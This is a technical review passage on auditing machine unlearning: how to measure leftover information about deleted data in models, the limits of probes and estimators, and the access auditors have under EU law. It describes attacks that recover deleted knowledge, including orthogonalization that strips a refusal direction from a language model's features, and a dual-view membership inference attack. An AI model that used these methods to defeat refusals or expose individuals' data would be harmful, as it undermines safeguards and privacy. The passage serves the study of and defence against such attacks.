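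The researchers also tested whether models with more remaining information are easier to attack, using two published attacks that recover deleted knowledge. One fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few harmless examples. The other, orthogonalization, edits the model's features while it runs, removing a direction associated with refusing to answer. The table shows how strongly each attack's success correlated with the amount of remaining information and with the results of Min-K%++, a membership inference test.

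| Model | Fine-tuning, remaining information | Fine-tuning, membership test | Orthogonalization, remaining information | Orthogonalization, membership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The paper describes these numbers both as correlations and as regression coefficients. If they are correlations, the remaining information accounts for 20% to 50% of the variation in attack success, and the membership test for 6% to 26%. This is better evidence for the measure than the bit counts, because a correlation depends on how the models compare with one another, not on whether the scale is right.

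However, the membership test was weak, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared 20 measures on TOFU, though not the one based on information decomposition. They tested how well each distinguished 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the four membership tests they tried, the best scored 0.907. The one discussed above scored lowest, at 0.816, and was also the least stable when they compressed the models or briefly retrained them on the forget set.

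The two probes can also assess individual questions. If they give probabilities $p_o$ and $p_u$ that a question belongs to the forget set, the risk score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_o+p_u)\,(1-|p_o-p_u|).$$

For a question about one deleted author, the original Llama's probe gave 0.95 and the unlearned model's probe gave 0.17, for a score of 0.12. For a question about another, the probes gave 0.92 and 0.85, for a score of 0.82, which suggests that unlearning had not worked for that author. When Goel and colleagues made the model decline to answer high-scoring questions, forget quality after RMU rose from 0.72 to 0.83. But the score requires features from both models for every question, so the company would have to keep running the original model, which still contains what it learned from the deleted data.

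### From a probe's errors to bits

Before decomposing the information, the researchers trained linear probes on every layer of the unlearned Llama models. The probes could pick out forget-set inputs after each of the major unlearning methods. The paper relates a probe's error rate to mutual information using Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a quantity from partial information about it.

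Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the inequality as a pair of questions. Suppose someone knows a probe's guess $\hat Y$ and wants to find out the true label, which has $M$ possible values. They can first ask whether the guess is right. If the probe errs with probability $p$, the uncertainty about this is $H_2(p)$, the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. If the guess is wrong, they must still find the right label among the other $M-1$. Therefore

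$$H(Y \mid \hat Y) \le H_2(p) + p\log(M-1).$$

A common simplification replaces $H_2(p)$ with its maximum of 1 bit and $M-1$ with $M$. This loosens the bound only slightly when there are many labels. If a probe identifies which of 200 equally likely authors a question is about with a 10% error rate, the full inequality shows that the features contain at least 6.41 bits about the author. The simplified one gives 5.88 bits.

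Goel and colleagues print the simplified form for the forget label, which has only two values. In bits, it is

$$p \ge H(Y) - I(Y;Z) - 1.$$

A two-valued label has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so the right-hand side is never above zero. The inequality is true but useless, because no error rate is below zero anyway. Scarlett and Cevher warn about this case and recommend the full inequality. With two labels, a wrong guess reveals the right answer, so the last term disappears. The features contain at least as much information as the guess, which gives

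$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - H_2(p).$$

If half the inputs belong to the forget set and a probe misclassifies 10% of all inputs, the features it reads must contain at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the label. This bound depends on the balance of the labels. If only a tenth of the inputs belong to the forget set, a probe can reach the same 10% error by always predicting "not deleted". The label's entropy is then 0.47 bits, so the bound is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0.

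The paper does not report what share of the inputs in its experiments came from the forget set. For RMU on Qwen, the removed and remaining information add up to 0.93 bits, which is possible only if that share was between about 35% and 65%.

The inequality also converts bits into a limit on guessing accuracy. With balanced labels, someone with 0.41 bits of information about each label can guess at most 86% of them correctly. With 0.08 bits the limit is 66%, and with 0.002 bits it is 53%. These limits would apply to a real attacker only if the figures covered all the information in the unlearned model. A probe's failure does not establish such a limit, because another decoder may still succeed, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found when training decoders to generate answers from hidden layers.

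## Why does the measured leakage depend on the decoder?

A decoder of unlimited power would find the same amount of information about the forget label in almost any network's features, whether the network had trained on the deleted data, unlearned it, or never trained at all. Measurements differ between networks only because real decoders are limited, so each result depends on the decoder as well as the network.

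### Why every network holds the same information

Let $X$ be an input, such as a photograph or a question, $Z$ the features a layer computes from it, and $Y$ the forget label. The input determines the label, since it either belongs to the forget set or doesn't. The layer computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, so the data processing inequality gives $I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$. Now suppose the layer never gives two inputs the same features. Someone could list the features of every input and look up which one produced a given $Z$. That makes $X$ a function of $Z$, so the inequality also holds in the other direction, and

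$$I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X) = H(Y).$$

The last step holds because knowing $X$ leaves no uncertainty about $Y$. If a tenth of the inputs belong to the forget set, the result is 0.47 bits for the original model, the unlearned model, the retrained reference and a network with random weights.

When an auditor feeds a deleted photograph into a network, the features contain information about the photograph because it was the input. Finding that information therefore doesn't show that the weights retained it. Bounds on the information in the weights avoid this problem because they treat the forget set as unknown and concern only what the weights reveal about it.

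Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, a standard language model gives any two different prompts different features at the last position. The proof assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution and that training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same features. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly from one layer's features at every position. The features at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so the algorithm tries candidates for the first token (a word or part of one) until the features match, then moves on to the next.

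The proof assumes smooth activation functions. ReLU units can give different inputs the same features because they turn negative numbers into zero, but two different photographs are unlikely to agree exactly on hundreds of features. Coarse rounding is a more serious exception. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of low-precision networks, uses the fact that $d$ features, each with $m$ possible values, together have an entropy of at most $d \log m$. Ten on-off features can hold only 10 bits, so a layer of them must merge some inputs if there are more than 1,024. A layer with 4,096 features of 8 bits each can hold up to 32,768 bits, ample room to keep prompts apart.

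### The information-bottleneck debate

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same difficulty in research on how deep networks learn. An influential experiment estimated how much information a small network's layers held about its inputs by dividing each feature's range into 30 bins and measuring which bins the inputs fell into. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, and the experimenters argued that this "compression" explained why deep networks do well on new data. But the true figure cannot fall in a network of that kind, because it is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for a finite list of them.

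Binning can create the effect even when no information is lost. Suppose four equally likely inputs give a feature the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With four equal bins between 0 and 1, each input has its own bin, and the estimate is 2 bits. Training then moves the values to 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99. Only two bins are now occupied, so the estimate drops to 1 bit, although the four values are still distinct.

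*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) concluded that the earlier experiments had been measuring how tightly the features cluster. The result also depends on bin size, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) shows that large enough bins make the estimate nearly zero. According to the summary in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), Saxe and colleagues also objected that ReLU networks did well on new data without showing compression. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks with on-off features, which can actually lose information. Compression was common but did not consistently go with better performance on new data.

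Jeon and colleagues cite the information-bottleneck principle as a motivation for their Information Difference Index. They use trained classifiers instead of bins, but the invariance argument applies to their results too. Their untrained network's features probably distinguished the photographs as completely as the retrained reference's did, but the untrained network scored far lower because the label was harder for the classifiers to extract.

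The problem is worse for the information decomposition that Goel and colleagues use. With unlimited decoders, the probes on the original and unlearned models could both predict the forget label exactly, so they would always agree. All the information would then count as remaining, whatever the unlearning method had done. The bit counts that Goel and colleagues report therefore measure what logistic regression can extract.

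### Usable information

A definition that includes the decoder avoids this problem. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed decoders, such as all logistic regressions. Each decoder $f$ takes the features $z$ and returns a probability for every label. The uncertainty that remains is the average log loss of the best decoder in the family:

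$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](y)\big].$$

Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ be the loss of the best decoder that does not see the features. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

Xu and colleagues require that any decoder in the family can be replaced by one that ignores the features, so usable information is never negative. It equals Shannon's mutual information if the family contains every possible function.

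Suppose a layer has two features, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input belongs to the forget set exactly when the two agree. Either feature alone reveals nothing about whether the input is in the forget set. Logistic regression can only add weighted features together, so it can do no better than predict 50% for every input, and the usable information is 0 bits. A decoder that can multiply the features identifies every input in the forget set, so for that decoder the usable information is 1 bit.

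If the network's next layer multiplies the features, logistic regression can read the answer directly from its output. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text may contain the same Shannon information about an opponent's plans, but a language-processing program can use only the plain text.

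Computation can increase usable information, which is the information a given family of decoders can extract, even though the data processing inequality forbids this for mutual information. A later layer can therefore reveal more to those decoders than an earlier one. A probe that fails on an early layer may succeed on a later one, so an auditor has to test both. The auditor also has to use the same family of decoders when comparing models, because otherwise a difference in measured leakage may come from the decoders.

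*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also defines a conditional version, which measures how much the features help a decoder that already has other information. If the decoder already has the input text, the measure would show what the network makes easier to read, excluding what the decoder could have read from the text itself. An auditor could then compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference on that measure.

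### Probes that generate answers

The decoders in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* generate text instead of predicting a forget label. For each hidden layer of an unlearned model, the researchers attached a copy of the model's final output layer and trained the copy to answer forget-set questions. They trained it on 80% of the question-answer pairs and tested it on the other 20%.

They ran the experiment on three benchmarks:

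- On TOFU, they used 400 questions about 20 deleted authors and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A second model judged whether each generated answer implied the correct one.
- On MUSE's news articles, they used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how much of the original wording or the correct answer appeared in the text.
- On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, they used the biology questions and a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 4.

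On TOFU, the models unlearned with almost all the methods leaked more from their hidden layers than from their outputs. On MUSE, the models' outputs reproduced little of the deleted articles, but the probes recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. For instance, when asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while a probe on layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

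The decoder's effect is most striking for RMU, the method that pushes features toward random targets. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced an early version of RMU, trained linear probes on half of the multiple-choice questions and tested them on the rest. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, and the paper concluded that the method had not merely hidden the information. In the later study, RMU again seemed to leak little on multiple-choice questions, with 31.2% accuracy compared with 41.6% for SimNPO, 42.5% for NPO and 25% for guessing. But when the probes generated full answers, RMU leaked substantially more than SimNPO or NPO.

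The generating probe is also linear at each step, since it multiplies the features by a matrix to score every token, but it differs from the four-way probe in other ways. On a model with 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 131 million weights, while a probe that chooses among four options has about 16,000. It also starts from a trained output layer, and the network processes each new token before the probe chooses the next. Its task and grading are different too. The result shows that RMU's features contain more information than the four-way probe could extract, but not which of these differences allowed the generating probe to extract more.

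### Was there a model that never saw the data?

The study probed the original and unlearned models but does not list a retrained reference among the models it tested. This is a serious gap, because even a retrained model would not score zero. *MUSE* (2024) reports a retrained model's scores on the news articles it had never seen. Scores go up to 100, and higher scores mean more overlap with the true text or answer.

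| Model | Continuing a deleted article | Answering questions about it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 |

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, the NPO model's output scored just 0.3 on continuing the articles. A probe that raised this to 20 would only bring it level with a model that had never read them. A model that never saw the deleted article might well guess the right year in the stag-party question too, because Elton John and David Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported long before the article appeared.

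The probes may also have learned some of the deleted facts themselves. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so a random 80/20 split would put about 16 questions about each deleted author in the probe's training data. Answers about the same author often share details such as a name, a nationality or a genre, which the probe could reuse on the test questions. The paper describes a split by question-answer pair and does not report keeping authors separate between training and test data. In the extreme case, by the invariance argument, a decoder that has memorised the deleted answers can map the features of any network to those answers, even if the network is untrained.

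Training the same probes on a retrained model would address both problems, because anything the probes learned on their own would help them on that model too. Holding out whole authors would also help. Without these controls, the experiment shows that suppressing an answer in the output leaves much of the related information accessible, but not how much of that information comes from training on the deleted data.

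### The theorem about outputs and features

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* also offers a theorem to explain why outputs can look clean when features do not. Let $A$ be the meaning of the correct answer, $C$ the prompt together with any earlier tokens of the answer, $Z$ the features, and $T$ the token that the model outputs. The researchers pick a direction $v$ in feature space and write the features as

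$$Z = z_0 + (\mu_A + \zeta)\,v + \xi,$$

where $z_0$ is the average, $\mu_A$ is the part along $v$ that depends on the answer, $\zeta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how much a step along $v$ changes the output layer's scores for different tokens relative to one another. The theorem has two halves:

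$$I(A;Z) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_A)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(A;T \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_A).$$

$N(\mu_A)$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance for a Gaussian. If $\mu_A$ is Gaussian with 15 times the variance of the noise, the features contain at least 2 bits about the answer. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the bound on the output is zero. The researchers conclude that a model's features can retain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal.

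However, the two halves measure different things, because only the bound on the output conditions on the prompt. In the paper's setup, the model computes the features $Z$ from the prompt $C$, so someone who knows $C$ learns nothing more from $Z$. Conditioning on the prompt in both halves would make the feature information zero as well.

The bound on the output also has a problem when every question has one correct answer. The prompt then determines $A$, so $I(A;T \mid C)$ is zero for any model, even one that answers every question correctly. A value of zero is therefore no evidence that the model has stopped revealing the answers.

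Dropping the prompt from both halves would not be enough either. If a network maps different questions to different features, the features determine the question, which determines the answer. $I(A;Z)$ then equals the full entropy of the answer, even in a network that never encountered the facts, so a high value does not show that the model kept any knowledge.

The assumptions also conflict. The proof assumes noise independent of the prompt and the answer, but if the prompt determines the features, nothing in them can vary independently of it. The theorem could apply to a model that adds random noise to its features, but the paper's model does not. And if there are only finitely many possible answers, the entropy power is zero, so the first half establishes only that the information is not negative.

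A simple example shows that the underlying idea is still correct. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be 2004 or 2005, and one feature is −1 for 2004 and +1 for 2005. The output layer multiplies this feature by 3 and adds the result to the scores of both answers. Only the difference between the scores affects the output probabilities, so the output reveals nothing about the feature. A decoder that adds the feature to only one score can read the full bit. Here both figures leave out the prompt, so the comparison is fair. Jeon and colleagues produced the same effect in a real network by changing only its final layer.

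### Detecting leakage and ruling it out

A probe that predicts the forget label better than chance on new inputs shows that the features contain usable information about it, but a stronger decoder may find more. If a family of decoders can already give any constant guess, adding decoders to it can increase the usable information but never reduce it. A low result might mean that the features contain little information about the label, or that the decoder is too weak to extract it.

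The probe has to be tested on new inputs, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. With 4,096 features and 400 examples, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly.

Goel and colleagues suggest that redundant information close to zero could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning". But they describe their estimator as a lower bound, and a lower bound of zero allows any amount of information. For example, if the unlearned model has the pair of features that agree only on deleted inputs, its logistic regression can do no better than 50% accuracy. The original model's probe must agree with it, so the estimated redundancy is zero, yet anyone who multiplies the two features can identify every deleted input.

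The certificate would depend on the decoder even with a perfect estimator. If decoders are unlimited, the redundancy is the label's full entropy even when the second model is a retrained reference, so a company that had retrained from scratch would fail. Limiting the decoders means that the certificate covers only those decoders.

Goel and colleagues call a high score an "undeniable red flag" for incomplete unlearning. That claim is too strong without a reliable score for a reference model retrained without the deleted data, since the probe may only be responding to names in the questions.

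An auditor can, in principle, rule out leakage to a stated family of decoders. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimate of usable information from a sample is within a known distance of the true value. This distance shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the family. If no decoder ever gives a label a probability below 0.7% and the auditor wants 95% confidence, the part of the error bound that does not depend on complexity is 0.39 bits with 10,000 inputs. With 400 inputs, it is about 2 bits, which is more than the entire label contains. Typical errors are much smaller, but guaranteeing an error below 0.1 bits would take over 150,000 inputs. The auditor also has to find the best decoder in the family, which is routine for logistic regression but not for deep networks.

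Training a model to defeat one set of decoders may not protect it from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes an unlearning method, PARS, that trains the model against generating probes on four of its layers. On TOFU, PARS reduced the output leakage score to 13.0, compared with 18.6 for NPO. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, both models scored 20.4. PARS held up better on MUSE, where the same treatment raised its score for continuing deleted articles from 0.9 to 26.8, and NPO's from 0.3 to 41.5. (Some of this increase may be new learning from the fine-tuning data, so a retrained reference would be useful here too.)

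### How much information can samples reveal?

Even with a suitable decoder, an auditor has to estimate information from a limited number of samples. The simplest estimator counts how often each pattern of features occurs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Its entropy estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ samples, a limit it reaches when every sample has a different pattern. Nothnagel and Geiger found that 10,000 images are enough for about ten on-off features, far fewer than a normal layer has.

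This estimator can also overestimate the information about the forget label. If every image has its own pattern, each pattern occurs with just one label, so the estimate equals the label's full entropy even if the features are random noise. A high estimate is therefore evidence of information only if the method tests its predictions on new inputs. Xu and colleagues point out that estimates from InfoNCE, the training objective behind Jeon and colleagues' index, cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With 256 images per batch, the limit is 8 bits, which is enough for a yes-or-no label because its entropy is at most 1 bit.

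McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that every method has a limit of this kind. Suppose a method turns $N$ samples into a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then for $N$ of at least 50, the bound it reports is, with probability at least 96%, no more than

$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

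The proof uses the fact that a sample without repeats gives little information about how many possible values the source has. If 10,000 draws are all different, the source might have infinitely many possible values or a few times $10{,}000^2$. In the second case, the entropy is slightly more than $2 \ln 10{,}000$ nats, and a method that is reliable for both sources cannot report a higher entropy than that.

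With 10,000 samples, the guaranteed lower bound can be at most 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. That is more than enough for a forget label, which has at most 1 bit, or for identifying which of 200 authors a question is about, which takes 7.6 bits. The limit matters when an auditor wants to know how much of a deleted text or photograph a model contains, since a guaranteed lower bound of 1,000 bits would require about $10^{149}$ samples.

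The limit is especially restrictive for information in the weights because each sample consists of a forget set and the weights from a complete training run. Even 100 runs could guarantee no more than about 20 bits. The limit does not apply to the bounds that Golatkar and colleagues computed, which are in the thousands of nats, because they are upper bounds and rely on knowing the distribution of the added noise. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large amounts of mutual information as the difference between two entropies. They found that this gave realistic values, but the result is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

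## What must an auditor have to compute these measures?

Besides a suitable decoder and enough samples, an auditor needs models and data to run the decoder on. White-box access to the unlearned model would provide the items in the first three columns of the table, but most of the measures require more. "To interpret" marks an item that the calculation does not use but that the auditor needs to separate residual information from what a model would reveal anyway.

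| Measure | Weights | Gradients | Internal features | Original model | Retrained reference | Forget set | Retain set | Training code and seeds | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL bound on the weights | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | two training runs per seed |
| Efficacy score | yes | yes | no | no | to interpret | yes | no | no | one gradient per deleted record |
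| Other Fisher measures | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | up to second derivatives at every training step |
| Information Difference Index | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | a sample | to train the reference | minutes, plus training the reference |
| Information decomposition | no | no | yes | yes | to interpret | yes | a sample | no | two logistic regressions |
| Generative probes | output layer | no | yes | no | to interpret | yes | no | no | one output layer trained per hidden layer |

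The other Fisher measures are Fisher information loss and smooth unique information, which both describe the original model.

An auditor can compute the index and the decomposition without having the model's weights. Both use only internal features, so a company could run the auditor's inputs itself and hand over the resulting features. Generative probes need continuing access, because the network has to process each new token before the probe can generate the next. They are also larger than they may seem. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a full set of probes has about 4.2 billion weights.

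But white-box access doesn't provide most of what the other columns require. Goel and colleagues write that their audit needs only two versions of the language model, but normally only the developer has the older one. The audit also needs inputs labelled as deleted or not deleted, though a sample of the retain set is enough. When Jeon and colleagues varied the ratio of deleted to retained images, their index ranked the unlearning methods in the same order. Using fewer layers and a smaller sample cut the time to compute the index for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 40–50 minutes to three or four.

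The bound on the weights requires the most access. Golatkar and colleagues define it over all the weights that a random training algorithm might produce, so the auditor has to rerun that algorithm with the company's code, data and seeds. The auditor also needs the covariance of the added noise and the weights from before the company added the noise. A company has little reason to keep those weights, and keeping them would defeat the purpose of the noise.

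Every measure requires the forget set, but a company that complies fully with a deletion request destroys its copies of those records and, ideally, the original model too. It then no longer has what an auditor would need to check the result. The person who asked for deletion may still have the records, but may not know which copies the company used or how it processed them. An audit therefore has to take place before the company destroys this material, or someone has to store it securely until the audit.

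### What a retrained reference costs

Jeon and colleagues trained their references on a machine with four Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics processors. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 155 minutes, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 2,662 minutes, or about 44 hours. Their own unlearning method took 5 minutes and 171 minutes on the same tasks. An auditor who trains a reference therefore uses all the computing time that the company saved by not retraining, and the company might as well deploy the reference instead of the unlearned model.

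Each reference is also valid for only one forget set. If the owner of the ImageNet network processed deletion requests in weekly batches, auditing every batch would require 52 references a year, or 96 days of computing on that machine. Averaging over ten seeds would take three such machines most of the year. Researchers still use the retrained model as the standard. When Lee and colleagues computed the index in 2026, they followed Jeon and colleagues' original procedure, including the reference.

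Training a reference is not feasible for a large language model. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet takes very roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Mills reports in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (2026) that the EU AI Act imposes extra testing duties on models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, over three million times as many. At the speed of Jeon and colleagues' machine, training one reference at that threshold would take more than 15,000 years. Developers use far larger clusters and finish in months, but they cannot repeat that training for each deletion request.

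Besides paying to train the reference model, someone would have to find every copy, quotation and translation of the deleted text in the training data and decide which of them belong to the forget set. Later stages of training also often use text written by earlier models, which may have learned from the deleted records.

Experiments on language models avoid the problem by deleting only fine-tuning data, a limitation that Goel and colleagues acknowledge. On TOFU, the reference starts from the same pretrained model as the original and then trains on the retained authors. Deleting 20 of the 200 authors leaves only 3,600 questions and answers to train on. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model on its customers' records could produce a reference with similarly little training. When the deleted records were part of pretraining, nobody has a reference model trained without them.

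### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can obtain depends on how the developer has released the model and on whether the law is on the auditor's side.

| Item | Model behind an interface | Open-weight model | Regulator with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients, internal features | no | yes | yes |
| Original model | saved answers at most | if the developer released it | if the company kept it |
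| Retrained reference | no | no | only if someone trains one |
| Forget set | the requester's own copies | the requester's own copies | from the company or the requester |
| Retain set | no | rarely | yes |
| Training code and seeds | no | rarely | if the company recorded them |

An outside auditor who can only reach a model through an interface cannot compute any of the measures in the first table. Lin, Ding and colleagues point out in *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) that users without privileged access cannot tell whether a company has unlearned their data, so the company can ignore their requests without being held to account. They cite Everalbum and Clearview AI as companies that kept personal data after people had asked them to delete it.

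An auditor who has the deleted records can run an open-weight model on their own computer to compute the efficacy score and train generative probes. If the developer released the model both before and after unlearning, the auditor can also compute the information decomposition. All three can be computed without a retrained reference, but the auditor needs one to interpret them properly. Finding comparison inputs is also difficult, since developers rarely publish their full training data. The auditor can use other text, but will not know whether the model trained on it, so a probe may detect a difference in training instead of the deletion.

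Releasing the original weights also lets anyone who downloads them keep a copy, so even perfect unlearning in the next version cannot remove the data from those copies.

A regulator can demand whatever the company has. If the company has no reference model, the regulator could order it to train one. That would be reasonable for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it would amount to building the model again.

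### Legal powers in the European Union

Article 92 of the EU AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission may do this to check compliance with the Act when the company has not provided enough information, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can ask the company for source code and for access to the model through application programming interfaces (APIs) or other technical means. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the article's text, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page, which uses the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, describes the same powers.

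An auditor could not compute any of these measures from source code alone, because it does not contain the trained weights. Under the European Commission's draft rules for evaluations, access could also include weights, internal access and the model's hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* mentions weights and infrastructure too. The Commission has since adopted the rules as Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, whose opening recital, published on EUR-Lex, repeats the Act's broader wording about APIs, technical means and source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover weights, and the draft suggests that the Commission reads it that way.

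The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Companies that refuse access face fines (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*) of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A request for information is a milder step than an evaluation of the model.

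However, neither purpose in Article 92 covers a person's request to have their data deleted. The right to be forgotten comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), although Goel and colleagues also name the AI Act as a source. National data protection authorities enforce this right under Article 58 of the GDPR. They can carry out data protection audits, obtain access to personal data, and order a company to provide any information they need for their work. Subject to procedural law, they can also enter the company's premises and examine its equipment. If they find a violation, they can order the company to erase data or stop processing it, and they can impose fines.

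Article 58 does not mention model weights, but the power to obtain all necessary information should cover the weights, the original model and the training records, even if a company argues that its weights are not personal data. A data protection authority therefore has the better legal basis for checking a deletion, although Article 92 and its implementing rules deal more directly with access to models.

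Auditors' capacity is also limited. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lin and colleagues study how an authority should use scarce inspectors, treating auditing as a game between the authority and a company. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, knowing that stricter unlearning makes its model worse. The authority chooses how many tests to run and declares a violation if any test fails. They prove that, in this game, the authority gets better value for money by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping it secret.

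If one failed test is enough to find a company in violation, running more tests raises the chance of wrongly accusing a compliant company. Suppose each test catches 30% of violations but also fails 5% of compliant companies. Five independent tests would catch 83% of violations and fail 23% of compliant companies. Real tests on the same weights and the same deleted records would tend to make the same mistakes, so five of them would probably catch fewer than 83% of violations.

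### The argument over white-box audits

Goel and colleagues call white-box access "a prerequisite for a meaningful and trustworthy audit". They compare it with software security, where reading the source code gives much stronger assurance than attacking the program from outside. Black-box tests would miss information that remains only in the features.

Their audit, though, is written from the point of view of a company checking its own work after a deletion request. Such a company already has both models and all the data. The argument shows that internal access reveals more, but not that an outsider should receive it.

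*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for giving outsiders more access. With the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, code and training data. For unlearning, outside-the-box access matters at least as much as the weights, because it covers most of the right-hand side of the access table.

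According to Mills, developers object to model evaluations because of the cost and the risk to their intellectual property. A model's design and the choice of its training data are trade secrets. Security is another concern, because someone could steal any additional copy of the weights and run the model without its safeguards. A third objection is privacy, since the retain set may contain records of millions of people who did not ask for an audit, and giving it to an auditor exposes them.

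Trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse a regulator. Article 78 of the AI Act already requires the Commission and its experts to protect confidential business information, including source code, and tax and competition authorities handle comparable secrets. The objection has more force against private auditors, who may also work for competitors. The security and privacy concerns apply to any auditor and grow with each item in the table that leaves the company.

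### What two versions of a model reveal

Holding both the original and the unlearned model creates a privacy risk that a guarantee about the unlearned model alone does not cover. Suppose a company publishes the mean of 100 numbers, 12.05, and after a deletion publishes the mean of the remaining 99, 12.00. The second mean is what retraining would give, so its KL divergence from the retrained reference is zero. But anyone who has both means can calculate the deleted number as 100 × 12.05 − 99 × 12.00 = 17.

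Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, show that the people whose data remains are at risk too. Let $M$ indicate which of a set of target records were in the training data, and let $s_o$ and $s_u$ be the outputs of the original and unlearned models on those records. Compared with seeing only the original model, the privacy knowledge gain is

$$\mathrm{Gain} = I(M; s_o, s_u) - I(M; s_o).$$

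By the chain rule, this equals $I(M; s_u \mid s_o)$, so a second model can never reduce what an attacker knows. The gain can be zero even when unlearning changes the outputs differently for training records and unseen ones, contrary to Xue and colleagues' theorem that it is positive exactly when this happens. For example, if unlearning ruined the model so badly that it gave the same output for every input, the size of the change could still differ between the two groups, but the ruined model would add nothing to what the original had already revealed.

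Their experiments support the claim better than the theorem does. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, removed 5% of the data, and estimated how much the removal changed predictions for 100 retained images and 100 unseen ones. Predictions for the retained images typically changed less because the network had memorised them.

The attack exploits this difference using only black-box queries. For each record, the attacker subtracts the original model's confidence in the correct label from the unlearned model's, which gives a change $\Delta$ between −1 and 1. The attacker then stretches this range to cover all real numbers with

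$$\phi(\Delta) = \log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}.$$

To learn what values to expect, the attacker trains imitation models on similar data and applies unlearning to them, then fits one bell curve to the values for their training records and another to those for unseen records. The attacker classifies a target as a training record if its value is more likely under the training-record curve.

Suppose both curves are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for training records and 0.4 for unseen ones. If the model's confidence in a record stays at 0.95, $\phi$ is 0, which is four times as likely for a training record as for an unseen one. If the confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, $\phi$ is −0.41, which is over 500 times as likely for an unseen record.

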